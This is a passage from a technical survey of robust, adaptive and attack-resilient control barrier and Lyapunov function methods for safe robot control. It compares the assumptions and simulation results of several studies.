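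The later *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) drops the CLF and gives an exact feasibility condition for the barrier alone. It tests the method on a simulated vehicle that moves twice as fast and turns one and a half times as fast as its model predicts. The vehicle avoided a round obstacle while chasing targets around it, but entered the unsafe set under the ordinary program. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* collects data only once the robust barrier condition has become infeasible, and uses the barrier to choose what to try. Its safety proof needs no prior model or backup controller, but it too restricts the true system to a certain class of functions.

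### Estimating a few unknown constants

If the designer knows the form of the error and lacks only some constants, the controller can estimate them and keep a guaranteed bound on the remaining error. Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026), in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+g(x)\,u+\phi(x)\,\theta,$$

where $\phi$ is known and $\theta$ is constant but unknown. The designer supplies a first guess and a number $E_0$ that the guess's error cannot exceed. The controller compares the machine's motion with the motion its current estimate predicts, both smoothed by a filter, and changes the estimate in proportion to the difference $e$. The estimate's error is then at most $E(t)$, where

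$$E(t)^2=E_0^2-2\Gamma\int_0^t\|e(\tau)\|^2\,d\tau$$

and $\Gamma$ is the adaptation gain. Each wrong prediction therefore tightens the bound by a known amount. A second calculation recovers the remaining error exactly once the motion has revealed the effect of every constant, and the controller uses whichever bound is smaller.

The margins are $\|L_\phi V\|E(t)$ and $\|L_\phi h\|E(t)$, where $L_\phi V$ and $L_\phi h$ measure how strongly $\theta$ affects $V$ and $h$. Both conditions are hard, with no slack. If the program always has a solution and that solution is continuous, the system converges to its goal and never leaves the safe set. If it starts outside, it enters the set by the time

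$$T=\frac{|h(x(0))|^{1-\rho}}{\gamma(1-\rho)},\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

because the barrier condition requires $h$ to rise at a rate of at least $\gamma|h|^\rho$ there. This deadline does not depend on $\theta$, but meeting it with a poor estimate takes more control effort.

The simulated system had two state variables, two inputs between $-3$ and 3, and a disc of radius 1.5 as its safe set. The true constant was 2 and the first guess was 0. Starting outside the disc, the adaptive controller entered it after 0.528 seconds, before the deadline of 2.324 seconds. A controller given the true constant took 0.636 seconds because it had no margin to speed it up. A third controller, which kept the first guess and used no margin, entered the disc but left again and never reached the goal.

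The third controller had neither margins nor adaptation, so that comparison does not separate their benefits. The adaptive controller also started with $E_0=2$, exactly the true error. If the bound is set too low, the proof no longer applies, and setting it too high may make the program infeasible at the start, when the margins are largest.

The theorem assumes feasibility, and a disc with the goal inside is a favourable case. A pillar in open space would create the same conflict as it does with a perfect model. The continuity assumption fails in the example, even for the controller that knows $\theta$. At the goal, the system drifts at speed 1 along the first coordinate. The program must cancel this drift with $u_1\approx-1$ just to one side of the goal, but it returns zero just to the other side, where the drift already carries the system towards the goal. The simulation still approached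 the goal, although the theorem does not strictly cover it.

### An attacker who changes the motor commands

Unlike wind, an attacker can time a disturbance for the worst moment. Rajabinezhad and Zuo (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs*, consider an attacker who adds a signal $a(t)$ to the actuator commands, so that the machine receives $u+a$. The signal may jump and may grow without limit, but no faster than some exponential $Me^{\kappa t}$, whose constants are not available to the controller. This setting excludes false sensor readings, which would give the quadratic program the wrong values of $V$ and $h$. A margin against altered commands would not correct those errors.

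With the size of the attack unknown, the controller uses a margin that grows over time. The barrier condition is

$$L_fh+L_gh\,u+\lambda h\ge\frac{\|L_gh\|^2}{\|L_gh\|+\varphi(t)}\,e^{\eta(t)},\qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt}=q\,\|L_gh\|,$$

where $\varphi(t)$ is positive and quickly decays to zero. The right side then approaches $\|L_gh\|e^{\eta}$, which is the robust margin against an attack of size $e^\eta$. As long as $q\|L_gh\|$ stays above $\kappa$, this margin grows faster than the attack can. The CLF condition has a similar term with its own growing gain, and slack as well.

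Rajabinezhad and Zuo prove a weaker kind of safety than forward invariance. The system may leave the safe set by a limited amount while the margin is still too small, but it returns within a finite time and then stays inside. The state also ends up in a bounded region if the slack stays bounded. Both results assume that the program is feasible and that the margin overtakes the attack after a finite time.

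The margin has a serious drawback, because $\eta$ can never decrease and grows even without an attack. In the yard, $\|L_gh\|=1$ everywhere outside the pillar's centre, so the margin grows like $e^{qt}$. With $q=1$, after five seconds the vehicle would have to drive away from the pillar at well over 100 m/s, so it could not stay in the bay. The method therefore suits machines for which $L_gh$ vanishes at the target. Actuator limits are also a problem, because an attack that keeps growing eventually exceeds any motor's range. Rajabinezhad and Zuo acknowledge that no program with a hard barrier can guarantee safety if the limits leave no valid input.

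The first simulation uses the scalar system $dx/dt=x+x(u+a)$, which must approach zero and keep $x\le1$. Under an attack with constant, oscillating and growing phases, the system broke the limit and became unstable with the ordinary joint program, but stayed within the limit with the new one. A stronger attack, which grew from about 30 to 43 within five seconds, briefly pushed the state over the limit before it returned. This is an easy test because $L_gh=-x$ is zero at the target, so the margin does not grow there, and the attack has no effect there either.

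The second simulation modeled a robot with one rotating and one sliding joint, whose arm had to extend to 1.5 m and never beyond 2 m. An earlier robust barrier method withstood two bounded attacks but failed under two growing ones. The new program kept the arm within its limit under all four attacks.

### What each guarantee assumes

The proofs replace one kind of required prior knowledge with another. All of them also require a $V$ or an $h$ that is still valid for the real machine.

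| Study | Main assumptions | Safety | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | bound on the disturbance, feasible program | for every disturbance within the bound | to a region around the goal, its size depending on the slack |
| Choi and colleagues | an original controller that survives long enough to train | no proof | no proof |
| Castañeda and colleagues | bound on the error's complexity, a safe direction at the start, unlimited inputs | with a chosen probability | no proof |
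| Dorsey and colleagues | form of the error, bound on the first guess, feasible program with a continuous solution | for every constant within the bound | to the goal |
| Rajabinezhad and Zuo | at most exponential attack, feasible program, margin that overtakes the attack | after a temporary violation | to a bounded region, if the slack is bounded |

Only Castañeda and colleagues prove that their program stays feasible, and they do so by letting the controller interrupt its task to collect data. For a machine whose unknowns are a few constants, such as its mass, the method of Dorsey and colleagues gives stronger guarantees if the designer can check feasibility separately. A fixed margin is the simplest choice when the disturbance is small and the designer can measure its maximum.

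All five studies used only simulations. Choi and colleagues point out that noise on real machines makes it harder to estimate $dV/dt$ and $dh/dt$ from successive measurements, and the methods that learn error terms depend on such estimates. Singh and colleagues derive their margins for a controller that updates continuously, but their simulated controller updates every 0.02 seconds. Their comparison includes a sampled-data method that adds a further margin for the motion between updates. With that method, the robot converged more slowly and looped near the goal.

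Related methods have been tested on physical systems. *Neural Barriers* (2026) corrects a barrier condition with a network that keeps adapting during operation, and sets its margin from the network's recent prediction errors. In 150-second runs, an adaptive robust barrier without the network violated the safety limits when the dynamics changed drastically. The learned barrier also let the machine pass closer to obstacles, which suggests that it needed less margin. For convergence, the humanoid with the backpack provides hardware evidence, but only for a CLF in the training reward.
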